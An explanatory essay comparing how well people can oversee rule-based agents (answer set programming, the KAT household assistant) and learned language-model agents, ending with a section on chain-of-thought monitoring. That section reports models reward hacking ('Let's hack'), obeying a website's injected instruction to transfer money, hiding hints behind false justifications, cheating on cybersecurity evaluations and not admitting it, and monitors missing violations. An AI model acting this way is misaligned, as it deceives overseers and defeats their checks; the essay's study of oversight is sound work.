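# Whether explicit symbolic reasoning makes multi-agent AI easier to oversee than learned models

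## Symbolic and learned agents, and what it means to oversee them

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly observes its situation and picks an action. A symbolic agent computes its choices from written facts and rules. Other agents use a learned model, typically a neural network, with parameters fitted to data. Oversight is people's ability to understand, predict, check and correct what agents do, and researchers disagree about whether written rules make it easier. The question gets harder when several agents work together or alongside people, because each agent's best action then depends on what the others will do. Most of the direct evidence comes from simulated teams and small studies with people.

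*Collaborate and explain on-the-fly* (Dodampegama and Sridharan, 2026) tests a rule-based assistant called KAT in a household simulator. The simulated scene resembles one in which a person and a household assistant make breakfast without talking, and the assistant does not know where the eggs are.

### A symbolic agent looks for the eggs

The symbolic assistant starts from a description of the kitchen. Some of it is fact: the fridge is an appliance, it is closed, and the assistant is standing by the sink. The rest is rules about change, which Dodampegama and Sridharan write in three forms. A causal law gives the effect of an action (opening an appliance causes it to be open). A state constraint rules out impossible situations (nobody is in two places at once). An executability condition forbids an action in certain circumstances (an agent cannot grab something from a closed appliance).

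Planning is a search for a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to the goal without breaking any of these rules. If the eggs are in the fridge, the search returns a plan to go to the fridge, open it, and take the eggs. Nobody had to write "open the door before reaching in", because the executability condition excludes every plan that lacks that step.

But the assistant does not know that the eggs are in the fridge. It needs a default, a rule that holds unless there is evidence of an exception, and "eggs are usually in the fridge" is one. Answer set programming is a way of writing rules and defaults so that a program called a solver can find the sets of beliefs and actions consistent with them. A rule has a conclusion on the left of an arrow and conditions on the right. The egg default, with a fallback, might look like this:

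```
at(eggs, fridge) ← not ¬at(eggs, fridge)
at(eggs, table)  ← ¬at(eggs, fridge), not ¬at(eggs, table)
```

These lines use two kinds of negation. The sign ¬ marks a statement as false. The word *not* is weaker and means that the program offers no way to derive the statement, as the review article *Answer Set Programming at a Glance* explains. So the first line places the eggs in the fridge unless something establishes that they are elsewhere, and the second places them on the table once the fridge is ruled out.

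This creates a small circle, since the solver must know what it cannot derive before it has finished deriving. The way out is to guess and check:

1. Take a candidate set of conclusions, M.
2. Delete every rule that depends on "not x" where x is in M.
3. Strike the remaining "not" conditions from the other rules, and derive everything that follows.
4. If the result is exactly M, then M is an answer set.

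Before the assistant has looked anywhere, the only candidate that passes is the one in which the eggs are in the fridge, so it plans to go there.

The assistant opens the fridge and sees no eggs. This observation adds the fact ¬at(eggs, fridge), which blocks the first rule and satisfies the condition of the second. The old answer set no longer passes the check. The new one has the eggs on the table, so the assistant changes its belief and replans without anyone changing the rules.

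Working systems also attach a time step to each fact, so withdrawing a conclusion can change what the system believes about earlier steps. *REBA* (2015), a robot architecture from an earlier stage of the same line of research, gives the example of a textbook that is usually in the main library. The robot looks there and doesn't find it. Because it assumes that things stay where they are unless something moves them, it concludes that the book was never in the main library and tries the auxiliary library next. When there are teammates, KAT can also consider that somebody moved the object, for example that the person may already have taken the eggs out.

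Reasoning of this kind, in which new information can lead an agent to withdraw an earlier conclusion, is called non-monotonic. Classical logic does not allow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) states the property of classical logic that defaults violate: if a conclusion φ follows from premises Σ, it also follows from Σ together with any further premises Σ′. If the assistant's rule had been a classical "eggs are always in the fridge", the empty shelf would have contradicted the conclusion without removing it, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction.

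This flexibility makes the rules harder to check by reading them. *Answer Set Programming at a Glance* gives an example in which a light is on if the power is on and the program cannot derive that the lamp is broken. Adding the fact that lightning struck, and a rule that lightning breaks lamps unless there is a lightning rod, turns the light off. Adding a lightning rod turns it back on. Someone who had checked only the rule about the light would wrongly expect it to stay on after the lightning strike when there is no rod. Readable rules can also leave the outcome unsettled, because some programs have several answer sets. For example, the rules "open if not closed" and "closed if not open" justify either result.

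### The same kitchen with a learned agent

A policy maps an agent's situation to its next action, whether a person wrote it or a training process produced it. A neural policy receives the situation as numbers, such as the positions of people and objects and what each person is holding. The network passes these numbers through layers of parameters and outputs a score for every available action. Reinforcement learning is one way to set the parameters. The agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward, for example for serving breakfast quickly, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make actions that led to reward more likely.

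A learned assistant might also walk to the fridge, because that worked in thousands of practice breakfasts. If the fridge is empty, the assistant's inputs change, and so do its scores for possible actions. It will probably go to the table next if enough of the practice breakfasts had eggs there. The two assistants could look identical from across the room. But the learned one contains no line that corresponds to "eggs are usually in the fridge", so an overseer has no line to question or delete, and the usual way to change the habit is more training.

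A language-model agent is a learned agent that works in text. It receives a description of the kitchen and a goal, then writes an action for other software to perform. Often it first writes a passage that works towards the action, called a chain of thought, which can look much like the symbolic agent's derivation. But the derivation is the computation that selected the symbolic agent's action, whereas a chain of thought may or may not describe what produced the language model's action.

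Many real systems combine symbolic and learned parts. KAT itself predicts its teammates' behavior with small learned decision trees and uses a language model to predict which task is likely to come next. Systems that deliberately combine learned models with explicit reasoning are usually called neurosymbolic. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) gives the usual reason for building them: symbolic methods are brittle when information is incomplete, and learned methods often lack explicit reasoning that a person could follow.

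### Teammates the agent has not met

An assistant helping someone cook should make toast if the person is already on the way to the fridge. To choose well, it has to predict what the person will do, though the two have never cooked together. Researchers call this problem ad hoc teamwork. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a problem in which the agent cannot agree on roles or signals with its teammates beforehand, it cannot change how they behave, and everyone shares a common objective, though some may have side goals that do not conflict with it.

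A common approach is to give the agent a list of teammate types, each a guess at the teammate's policy, and have it update the probability of each type as it observes the teammate's actions: P(type | actions) ∝ P(actions | type) × P(type). This works to the extent that the real teammate resembles a type on the list. The agent will still assign one of the types to a person who behaves like none of them.

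Agents that learn together have a different problem. In self-play, an agent trains with copies of itself, and the copies settle on conventions, which are regular patterns of behavior that solve a coordination problem when other patterns would have worked equally well. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes such agents as committing to arbitrary conventions, which break down when a partner has learned different ones. The standard example is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and may give only limited hints. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) cites the finding that policies which score well together in Hanabi fail with partners trained separately. A high team score is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will behave with other partners, and *The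 Convention Gap* (2026) draws the same conclusion about human partners from earlier work.

The problem remains when agents communicate in plain language. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, gave pairs of language-model agents a six-by-six maze, hid a different half of it from each, and required both to agree on every move. Nearly all of the 32 models tested did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than when they worked alone with both half-maps. In one exchange, an agent gave positions as row and column without saying so, and its copy read them as column and row. The mistake was hard to notice because the start and goal were at (1,1) and (5,5), which are the same in either order. Larger models tended to do better, so the size of the gap has probably changed since these 2025 models were tested. But the exchange still shows that agents can misunderstand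 each other even when each message is readable on its own.

Understanding each agent separately may not be enough for an overseer. The assistant's next step depends on what it predicts its human teammate will do, and in KAT that prediction comes from a learned component. An overseer who knows every rule in the kitchen program still has to know that prediction.

### Four tasks for the overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, describe human oversight as supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with the authority to influence what it does. They argue that oversight reduces risk only if that person has the power to make a difference, knows enough about the situation, stays in control of their own actions, and wants to do the job. Someone who understands everything but has a broken stop button lacks the power to make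 a difference, as does someone who can only watch.

What the person has to accomplish divides into four tasks:

- Finding out why an agent took an action. Why did the assistant walk to the table?
- Predicting its next action. If the eggs are not on the table either, where will it go?
- Spotting a bad policy before anyone uses it. Will the assistant ever leave the fridge open all night?
- Correcting it. The household now keeps its eggs in the pantry, and the assistant has to act on that from tomorrow.

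Being good at one of these doesn't guarantee being good at another, partly because each requires a person to take in a different amount. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) offers a strict standard of transparency, under which a person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. It also notes that a decision tree can grow very large while the path to any single decision stays short. A person can therefore explain one action from its path alone, but has to examine the whole tree to be sure that no branch holds a bad decision. Correcting an agent is also different from understanding it, because a stop button works on an agent that nobody understands, and a person can follow a rule perfectly well yet fail to foresee what deleting it will do, as with the lamp.

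Seeing how a model works can help people predict its output but make them worse at correcting its errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple formula. Everyone saw the same predictions, but some people saw the formula's workings and others a black box, and the formula used either two features of the apartment or eight. People who saw the workings of the two-feature formula were best at guessing what it would predict. Yet those who could see the workings were worse at correcting the formula's large errors on odd apartments, ones with more bathrooms than bedrooms. This difference nearly vanished when the screen pointed out that an apartment was unusual, which suggests that the extra detail had kept people from noticing. The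 experiments tested laypeople using a price formula, which is very different from overseeing a team of agents.

### Inspectable rules and legible behaviour

An agent is inspectable if people can examine the facts and steps that produced its choice. Its behaviour is legible if an observer can infer what it intends just by watching it. These two properties are easy to confuse.

The idea of legibility comes from work on robot motion. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, define legible motion as motion that lets an observer "quickly and confidently infer the correct goal". They model the observer as inferring the probability of each possible goal G from the path seen so far: P(G | path) ∝ P(path | G) × P(G). The sooner the true goal becomes the most probable, the more legible the motion. Motion is predictable, in their sense, when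 it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect, which the model treats as the path that minimizes a cost function.

Legibility and predictability can conflict. Suppose a robot is reaching for eggs that stand beside the milk. A person who knows the eggs are the target would expect a straight reach, but for most of its length that motion would suit the milk just as well. A reach that swings wide on the egg side reveals the goal early, but nobody would have predicted it. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) had already reported this conflict in experiments. The later study also found that, past a certain point, exaggerated motion confused people and made them less confident about what the robot was doing.

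Neither property depends on written rules. A symbolic assistant whose rules are all visible may still take the shortest path and leave the person at the stove unsure of its goal. A learned policy rewarded in training for making its goal obvious could become legible without containing any rules a person can read. Which property matters more depends on who is asking and when. The person at the stove has about a second and can only watch. An engineer who wants to know the next day why the assistant dropped the eggs has all morning, and needs the facts and steps behind the action.

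### Three views

One view is that agents should reason with explicit rules, because people can then read, question and edit the facts and steps behind each choice. Another is that people can oversee learned agents by reading what they write, including their chains of thought, and by examining the activity inside their networks. A third is that learned models should choose the actions, and explicit rules should check those actions and block or flag any that break a written requirement.

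## The case for agents that reason with explicit rules

People who favor explicit rules want the rules that produce an agent's decision to explain it too. Suppose a household assistant doesn't get eggs from the fridge because it has a rule against fetching what a teammate is already fetching. If it reports that rule and its belief that its teammate is getting the eggs, someone can check the belief, and can change the rule if it is bad. A neural policy might make the same choice, but a separate process would have to explain it, and someone would then have to check whether the explanation is true.

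### Explanations that match the decision

A black box is a model that is too complicated for people to follow, or that its owner keeps secret. One way to explain it is to build a simpler model that imitates it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that the simpler model must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the black box on every input, people could use it instead. If it matches on 90% of cases, it misdescribes the other 10%, and a reader can't tell which cases those are.

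A model that closely imitates another can still mislead, because it may reach the same outputs in a different way. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica built a linear model to imitate the scores. That model depended on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, since age and criminal history both correlate with race in the data. If so, the scores could still be unfair, but a court would have a different problem to fix.

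Rudin's alternative is a model that people can read in full. On data from Broward County, Florida, an algorithm called CORELS produced this one, which predicts arrest within two years:

```
if male and aged 18–20                → arrest
else if aged 21–23 with 2–3 offenses  → arrest
else if more than 3 offenses          → arrest
else                                  → no arrest
```

The short rule list was about as accurate as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 inputs. Longer forms are also more likely to contain typing mistakes. Rudin notes that if 1% of entries are wrong, more than half of the forms will contain an error (1 − 0.99^130 is about 73%). A judge who reads the short list can also see that it leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. COMPAS leaves this out too, but many judges may not know that.

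Nobody wrote these rules by hand. CORELS learned them from data, by searching for the rule list f that minimizes

error(f) + λ × size(f)

where error is the share of training cases that the list gets wrong and size is the number of rules. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to remove at least one percentage point of error. Searches like this are computationally hard in general, though CORELS took less than a minute on the Florida data. Rudin concedes that readable models often need more computing and more expertise than black boxes, and that many organizations have nobody who can build them.

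Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tables of data with meaningful columns. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm made at most a 1% difference on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results helped more, because it helped the team find mistakes in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose. Rudin therefore suggests a rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs as well.

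A household agent is a harder case than tabular data because it has to turn what it sees into facts and then choose a series of actions whose effects depend on one another. Rudin accepts that deep learning has large advantages in computer vision, but expects that researchers can build in some interpretability without losing accuracy. The point about faithfulness therefore applies to agents more easily than the point about accuracy does.

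COMPAS also shows a limit of written rules, which can't help an overseer who isn't allowed to see them. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if its owner published it.

### What an agent should be able to explain

Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, describe a robot that plans and carries out a military mission and then attends a debriefing, where it gives a summary and answers its supervisor's questions. They expect this to be much harder than explaining separate choices as they arise, as a recommender system might. Their name for the general ability is explainable agency, and they divide it into four abilities:

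- The agent can explain the decisions it made while planning, including the alternatives it considered, what it expected from each, and why it chose as it did.
- It can report what it did, in more or less detail as the listener needs.
- It can explain how events departed from the plan and how it adapted.
- It can put all this in terms that people use, such as beliefs, goals and activities.

To explain its actions, an agent needs a memory of its own decisions. Langley and colleagues want it to record the options, their estimated values and its reasons while it is deciding, so that it can look them up later. Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, accepts only genuine insight into why the agent acted, not a plausible story made up afterwards, and concludes that opaque policies learned from large training sets "will not suffice". If a self-driving car swerves into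 another car, for example, it should be able to report that this was the only way to avoid a jaywalker.

Langley allows an agent to use numerical scores as well as symbolic goals, because scores show how it traded one aim against another, but excludes any decision procedure that nobody can examine. Neither paper tests an agent against the requirements it sets out. In 2017 Langley and colleagues knew of no system that had all four abilities.

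### How KAT chooses an action

Dodampegama and Sridharan designed KAT, the household assistant from the breakfast example, with these four abilities in mind. In its notation, the three kitchen rules from that example look like this, where A is an agent, E an appliance, O an object, and L1 and L2 are locations:

```
causal law:              open(A, E) causes opened(E)
state constraint:        ¬at(A, L1) if at(A, L2), L1 ≠ L2
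executability condition: impossible grab(A, O) if on(O, E), ¬opened(E)
```

A script combines the rules with a record of what the agent has observed and done, and translates both into an answer set program. The solver returns an answer set that contains a plan. An entry such as occurs(open(ad_hoc_agent, fridge), 1) means the agent will open the fridge at step 1, and holds(in_hand(ad_hoc_agent, milk), 3) means the agent is predicted to be holding the milk at step 3. The plan therefore comes with a forecast of the world at every step, which KAT searches when somebody later asks a question.

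With one agent and one human, the simulated home already has about 10^25 possible states. KAT handles this by describing the home at two levels of detail. The coarse description has a kitchen, and the fine one divides it into a table, a counter and a fridge. KAT also leaves out objects irrelevant to the task and builds a new program for each decision from what remains. To reproduce a decision, an overseer would need the program built for it as well as the full set of rules.

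The solver also needs a prediction of what its teammates will do next, which KAT learns to make from examples. It uses "fast and frugal" trees, which are decision trees that can stop with an answer after any question. Each tree gives a yes or no for one action, such as whether the human will grab a book, and another small tree combines the answers into a single prediction. The inputs include the teammate's last two actions, its position, what it is holding, the current task and whether it is a weekday. Trees built from 1,000 examples predicted the simulated human's actions with 85% accuracy. KAT adds the predicted action to the program as a future event and plans around it.

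The trees are learned, but a person can read them, much like a CORELS rule list. Even so, a readable tree may not give much of a reason for its prediction. Dodampegama and Sridharan's *Explanation and Knowledge Acquisition in Ad Hoc Teamwork* shows a tree from an earlier version of KAT, which played a guard in the simulated game Fort Attack. The tree predicts an attacker's move from the attacker's distance to the center of the field, one guard's angle to that center, and another guard's position. The three tests are easy to follow, but it is hard to see why an attacker would move on that basis.

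The hardest part to inspect is GPT-4o mini, a language model that predicts the household's next task. If it predicts lunch after breakfast, the agent can take the lunch ingredients out of the fridge while getting the eggs for breakfast. A separate validator removes or reorders implausible predictions, and the solver then plans for the next predicted task as part of its goal.

| Part of KAT | Kind | What a person can inspect |
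|---|---|---|
| Rules, defaults and recorded observations | Symbolic | Each rule and fact |
| Answer set solver | Symbolic | The plan and the expected state at each step |
| Prediction of teammates' actions | Learned | The branches of each tree |
| Anticipation of the next task | Learned | The proposed tasks, but not how the model arrived at them |

The language model influences the agent's goals, but the solver still has to find a plan that obeys the rules before the agent can act. If a person asks why the agent took out lunch ingredients at breakfast time, KAT can trace the action to the goal of making lunch. It has no procedure for tracing why the language model predicted that lunch would come next.

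### Four kinds of question

Even the symbolic part does not automatically come with a useful explanation. Fandinno and Schulz (2018), in *Answering the "why" in Answer Set Programming*, point out that with guess-and-check solving, the only explanation for why something is an answer set is that it meets the definition. Researchers have spent some twenty years developing separate procedures that reconstruct a more useful justification from the rules.

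Those procedures can give different justifications for the same answer set, even when each is faithful. Suppose the solver is given the earlier pair of rules, "open if not closed" and "closed if not open", and returns "open". The door is open because it is not closed, and it is not closed because it is open. Some methods explain each "not", while others treat it as an assumption and stop there.

KAT answers a question by searching its rules and answer set for relevant information. *Explainable Reasoning and Learning in Ad Hoc Teamwork*, by Dodampegama and Sridharan, gives step-by-step procedures for doing this for four kinds of question identified in earlier work on explainable planning.

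When KAT is asked "Why did you do that?", it checks the later actions in the plan for executability conditions that would have blocked them at the time of the action in question. It then picks out the facts in those conditions that the action changed, and gives them as the reason, because changing them made a later action possible. If the action was the last in the plan, the answer refers to the goal.

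To answer "Why didn't you do something else?", KAT first checks whether an executability condition ruled out the alternative at that step, then whether the alternative lacked a condition it needed to take effect. If neither check gives a reason, KAT adds the alternative to the plan and compares the costs. The Fort Attack guard used this comparison to explain that it had not moved to a certain square because the move would have raised the cost of its plan from 7 to 8. But if the alternative costs no more than the original plan, the procedure returns nothing. That may happen often in a kitchen, where the agent could do many jobs in either order.

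This procedure also falls a little short of what Langley asked for. KAT does not look up the options it evaluated while planning, and the solver may never have evaluated the alternative. The answer is still true of the program, since the reported rule does forbid the action, or the longer plan does have a higher cost. But it explains why the alternative was unavailable or worse, which is not quite the same as explaining how the agent came to choose.

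"Why did you believe that?" sends KAT to a rule that has the belief as its conclusion. It reports the facts that met the rule's conditions, and it can trace those facts back through further rules to form a tree. In Fort Attack, somebody asks the guard why it believed an attacker was in range. The guard is at column X2 and row Y2, facing south, and the attacker is at column X1 and row Y1. The rule puts the attacker in range if

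4 ≤ Y2 − Y1 ≤ 5 and X2 − 2 ≤ X1 ≤ X2 + 2.

With the guard at (7, 13) and the attacker at (9, 9), the rows differ by 4 and the columns by 2, so the attacker is just in range. If the guard had been in column 6, the attacker would have been out of range. A person can do this calculation on paper and, if they think the range is wrong, say which number to change.

When several rules support the same belief, KAT picks one to report. A person could fix that rule and find that the agent still holds the belief, because another rule that the explanation left out also supports it. Asking for the full tree would reduce that risk.

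KAT answers "What if?" questions by simulation. It starts from its latest estimate of the situation, using the trees to predict what the others will do and its own planner to decide what it would do. It moves forward one step at a time until it reaches the moment in question, substitutes the hypothetical action, and reports what follows. The further ahead that moment is, the more the answer depends on the trees. At 85% accuracy, three predictions in a row would all be right about 61% of the time if errors were independent.

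### The bread slice and the water glass

Dodampegama and Sridharan illustrate the procedures with a breakfast example. The bread slice is in the toaster and the water glass is in the bedroom, while the agent and the simulated human are in the kitchen. The agent's 23-step plan begins with finding the bread slice, picking it up and putting it on the table.

A questioner asks why the agent found the bread slice in step 1. The next action in the plan is to grab the slice, so KAT looks for rules that can block a grab. It retrieves this one (without the conditions that say what type of thing each letter stands for):

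```
¬occurs(grab(R, O), I) ← ¬holds(found(R, O), I)
```

An agent cannot grab an object before finding it. KAT looks in the answer set for the fact found(ad_hoc_agent, bread_slice), which is missing at step 1 and present at step 2. The agent therefore answers that it had not yet found the slice at step 1 and wanted to grab it in step 2.

The questioner then asks why the agent did not find the water glass in step 1. KAT looks for a rule that can block a search and retrieves one meant to stop the agent from looking for things a teammate has found. The answer set contains agent_found(human, waterglass) at step 1, so the agent answers that it predicted the human would find the glass. That fact is in the answer set because the learned trees predicted that the human would look for the glass at step 0, not because anyone had observed the human finding it.

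In print, the rule looks like this:

```
¬occurs(find(R, O), I) ← ¬holds(agent_found(T, O), I)
```

Read literally, the rule forbids the agent to look for objects that its teammate T has *not* found. That would have ruled out the bread slice and allowed the glass. The second ¬ is probably a misprint, since the agent's answer makes sense only without it. However, the symbol appears in both the journal article and the workshop paper with the step-by-step procedures. The example illustrates both sides of the argument. A reader can find the mistake because the rule is one line long and the explanation points straight to it, but only by reading the rule closely.

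Next the questioner asks why the agent thinks the human will grab the glass in step 2. This time KAT gets the answer from the trees by following the branches that led to the prediction, and the agent answers that it predicts the human wants to bring the glass to the table. This answer probably claims more than the branches support, because the trees' inputs include the objects needed for the task but nothing that records what the human wants. Finally, the questioner asks what would happen if the human grabbed the cutlets instead. KAT simulates the step, and the agent answers that the cutlets would be in the human's hands in step 3.

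The answer about the glass shows why supporters want explicit rules. It separates the rule from the prediction, so a person can see which one needs to change. If the human never meant to fetch the glass, the rule was reasonable but the prediction was wrong, and the trees need revising. The rule has to change instead if the household would rather have the assistant fetch glasses whatever the human is doing. Someone who only watched the assistant ignore the glass could not tell whether the rule or the prediction was at fault.

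In a second version of the scene, the human starts by taking the bread slice, which the agent had planned to take first. The agent makes a new plan that starts with the cutlets. When asked why it did not grab the bread, the agent answers that the human was holding it, and KAT can display the rules and facts behind that belief as a tree. This is a simple case of the third of Langley's abilities, explaining a departure from the plan. None of the experiments had a person use such an answer to repair a rule or a tree.

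### The explanation test

Dodampegama and Sridharan tested the procedures with 32 questions of the four kinds about selected steps in 10 configurations of the simulated home. They scored the facts KAT retrieved for its answers on precision (the share of retrieved facts that belonged in the answer) and recall (the share of facts belonging in the answer that KAT retrieved).

| Question | Precision | Recall |
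|---|---|---|
| Why did you do that? (action justification) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Why didn't you do something else? (contrastive) | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Why did you believe that? (belief justification) | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| What if? (counterfactual) | 1.00 | 0.78 |

KAT made no errors on questions about why it had acted. About one in nine facts in its answers to "why not" and "why did you believe" questions did not belong there. For "what if" questions, everything it retrieved was correct, but it missed 22% of what the answers should have included.

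These are good scores from a small test, and the test is older than KAT's 2026 description. *Reasoning and Explanation Generation in Ad hoc Collaboration* (Dodampegama and Sridharan, 2024) reported the same number of questions and configurations for an earlier system, REACT, and all eight scores are identical to two decimal places. REACT learned its trees from 100 examples instead of 1,000, and its test configurations came from a single breakfast task. A new experiment on a changed system would be unlikely to match every score, so it is safer to count the two reports as one test.

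The researchers counted an answer as correct if it contained the facts it should have, according to answer sets saved from the agent's own runs. The test therefore checks whether an explanation matches the agent's reasoning, the property Rudin and Langley care about, but not whether the agent was right about the kitchen. If the agent wrongly believed that the human had found the glass, an explanation citing that belief would still count as correct.

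The earlier Fort Attack experiments show how much an agent's explanations depend on the rules it has. Dodampegama and Sridharan asked the guard 27 questions, once with a set of rules it had learned for itself and once without them. They were basic, such as the rule that an agent can't shoot a target that is out of range. Without them, recall on "why did you do that?" questions fell from 1.00 to 0.34, while precision stayed at 1.00. Every reason the guard gave was correct, but it left out about two thirds of the reasons for its actions, and a person reading its answers might not have noticed that anything was missing.

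No people took part in the household test. The "human" was another answer set program with its own preferences, such as toasting the bread before preparing the cereal. Dodampegama and Sridharan write that involving a real person would have made it infeasible to run enough trials. That is a fair reason for simulating the teammate over a hundred task routines, but a weaker one for not having people assess the explanations, since a person could read 32 answers in an afternoon.

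Langley and colleagues argued that human judgments should be central to evaluating such agents. They suggested asking people to rate the clarity of the agent's answers, and testing whether people who have talked to the agent can predict what it will do. The book *Explainable Agency in Artificial Intelligence Research and Practice* also recommends studies with human subjects. *Explainable Agency in Ad hoc Collaboration between Humans and Embodied AI*, Dodampegama and Sridharan's short February 2026 summary of the REACT work, lists experiments with human-controlled avatars as future work.

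## The case for overseeing learned agents through their own words and internal activity

KAT can explain its choices because someone wrote down how its kitchen works. But when its designers wanted it to guess the household's next task, they used a language model instead of writing more rules. Many other tasks are also hard to write rules for. *An Alien Mind*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), describes language models that operate computers, collaborate with people and each other, and carry out research projects. Nobody has written adequate rules for running a research project. If people could oversee only agents that follow written rules, they could not oversee these models.

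People who favor learned agents think oversight is still possible, because language-model agents do much of their work in ordinary language. They write plans before they act and send each other messages, all of which people and other models can read. Researchers also have tools that translate some of the network's internal activity into words, which they can use when the text leaves something out.

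### How a monitor reads a chain of thought

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). They describe a monitor as an automated system that reads an agent's chain of thought and other relevant information, and flags anything suspicious. Other software can then block the agent's action, replace it with a safer one, or send it for closer review. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the monitor is typically another language model and may read the agent's actions as well as its reasoning.

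Suppose a language-model assistant is about to throw away a full carton of eggs. The eggs may have gone bad, or the assistant may be emptying the fridge because an empty fridge earns a high tidiness score. The action looks the same in both cases, but if the chain of thought mentions the score, a monitor can flag the action before the assistant carries it out.

Korbak and colleagues report that models often reveal misbehavior outright in their chains of thought. Some that exploited flaws in their training rewards wrote "Let's hack", and another wrote that it was transferring money because a website had instructed it to. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring chains of thought can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

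Reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem at length before they answer, can write down incriminating things because of how companies train them. In the simplest version of this training, the reward depends only on the final answer and not on how good the reasoning looks, so the reasoning can contain things that the training discourages in the answer. A model merely prompted to think aloud lacks this advantage, because its training has shaped everything it writes to look helpful and harmless.

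Developers have a reason not to punish reasoning that looks bad. Doing so may stop the text from reflecting how the model reaches its decisions, without changing the decisions. Korbak and colleagues warn that milder pressures, such as rewarding short reasoning, could have the same effect. They don't reject all such training, since some of it might make models reason more safely.

### Why hard problems leave a written trace

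On hard enough problems, a model has to write out its reasoning. Nearly all leading language models use a design called the Transformer, which splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token up through a stack of layers. Information can move up the stack and from earlier tokens to later ones, but it can't move back down. The model can only get a result from its top layers to its bottom layers by writing it as a token and reading it back in.

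The number of layers therefore limits how many steps the model can take in a row without writing. If L is the number of layers and n is the number of tokens in the chain of thought, the longest run of steps that build on one another is roughly

```
without writing:  L
with writing:     L × n
```

A model with 100 layers can do about 100 sequential steps of computation to produce one token, and about 100,000 if it writes 1,000 tokens. Korbak and colleagues compare the chain of thought to working memory, where a person keeps intermediate results during a long calculation.

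This shows that the text contains information the model is using, but not that people can understand it. A model could use words with private meanings. Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly don't, because they learned language from human writing and tend to use it the way people do. They warn that more training on outcomes alone could weaken this tendency.

Models also think aloud out of habit when they don't need to, but a monitor can't count on this. Throwing away the eggs takes hardly any reasoning, so the assistant might do it without writing down why. Sabotaging a research project for weeks undetected would probably take a lot of planning. Korbak and colleagues expect many of the most severe harms to need difficult reasoning, though they call this an open question.

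### What the text can leave out

A chain of thought can be easy to follow and still omit reasoning that mattered. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore scores legibility and coverage separately. Legibility is whether a person can follow the written reasoning, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning someone would need to reach the answer. Coverage is harder to judge by reading, because a missing reason doesn't leave a visible gap.

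Researchers can test whether a model leaves reasons out of its explanations by giving it a hint and checking whether it mentions the hint. In April 2025, a team at Anthropic gave two models test questions with hints about the answers. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%, according to an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). The team also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often wrote false arguments for those answers instead of mentioning the hint.

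These results are worrying, but they don't refute the argument from hard problems. Following a hint takes little reasoning, so the experiment tested what the models write down by habit, not what they need to write down to solve a hard problem. Requiring an explanation to mention the hint is also a strict test of faithfulness. Exame describes later work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who found that a hint can shape the written steps without being explicitly mentioned. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures.

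AISI found similar omissions in newer models on more realistic work. It ran five leading models 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated, for example by looking up answers online (Help Net Security, *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*, 2026). Some wrote almost no reasoning for the step where they cheated. When AISI asked the models about it afterwards, they both named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. Sometimes a model reasoned about whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway, which left written evidence that a monitor could detect.

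Giving a monitor more text can even make it miss more violations. In a simulated security test that Exame also describes, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of runs in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. It missed 19% of them when given only the actions, and 51% when also given the full chain of thought. OpenAI has not published the number of records or explained the result. Perhaps a plausible reason in the chain of thought made a bad action look acceptable. AISI also points out that models from the same family may have similar blind spots. A developer could run the monitor with and without the chain of thought and flag an action if either check finds a problem. In this test that would have missed no more than 19%, although it would probably raise more false alarms.

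### Models that need to write less

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In a May 2026 report, AISI predicted that the foundations of oversight would erode without effective intervention. One of its researchers, Jordan Taylor, thought at the time that oversight was still "pretty decent", since people could usually catch a model that deliberately did something bad. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties behind monitorability were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

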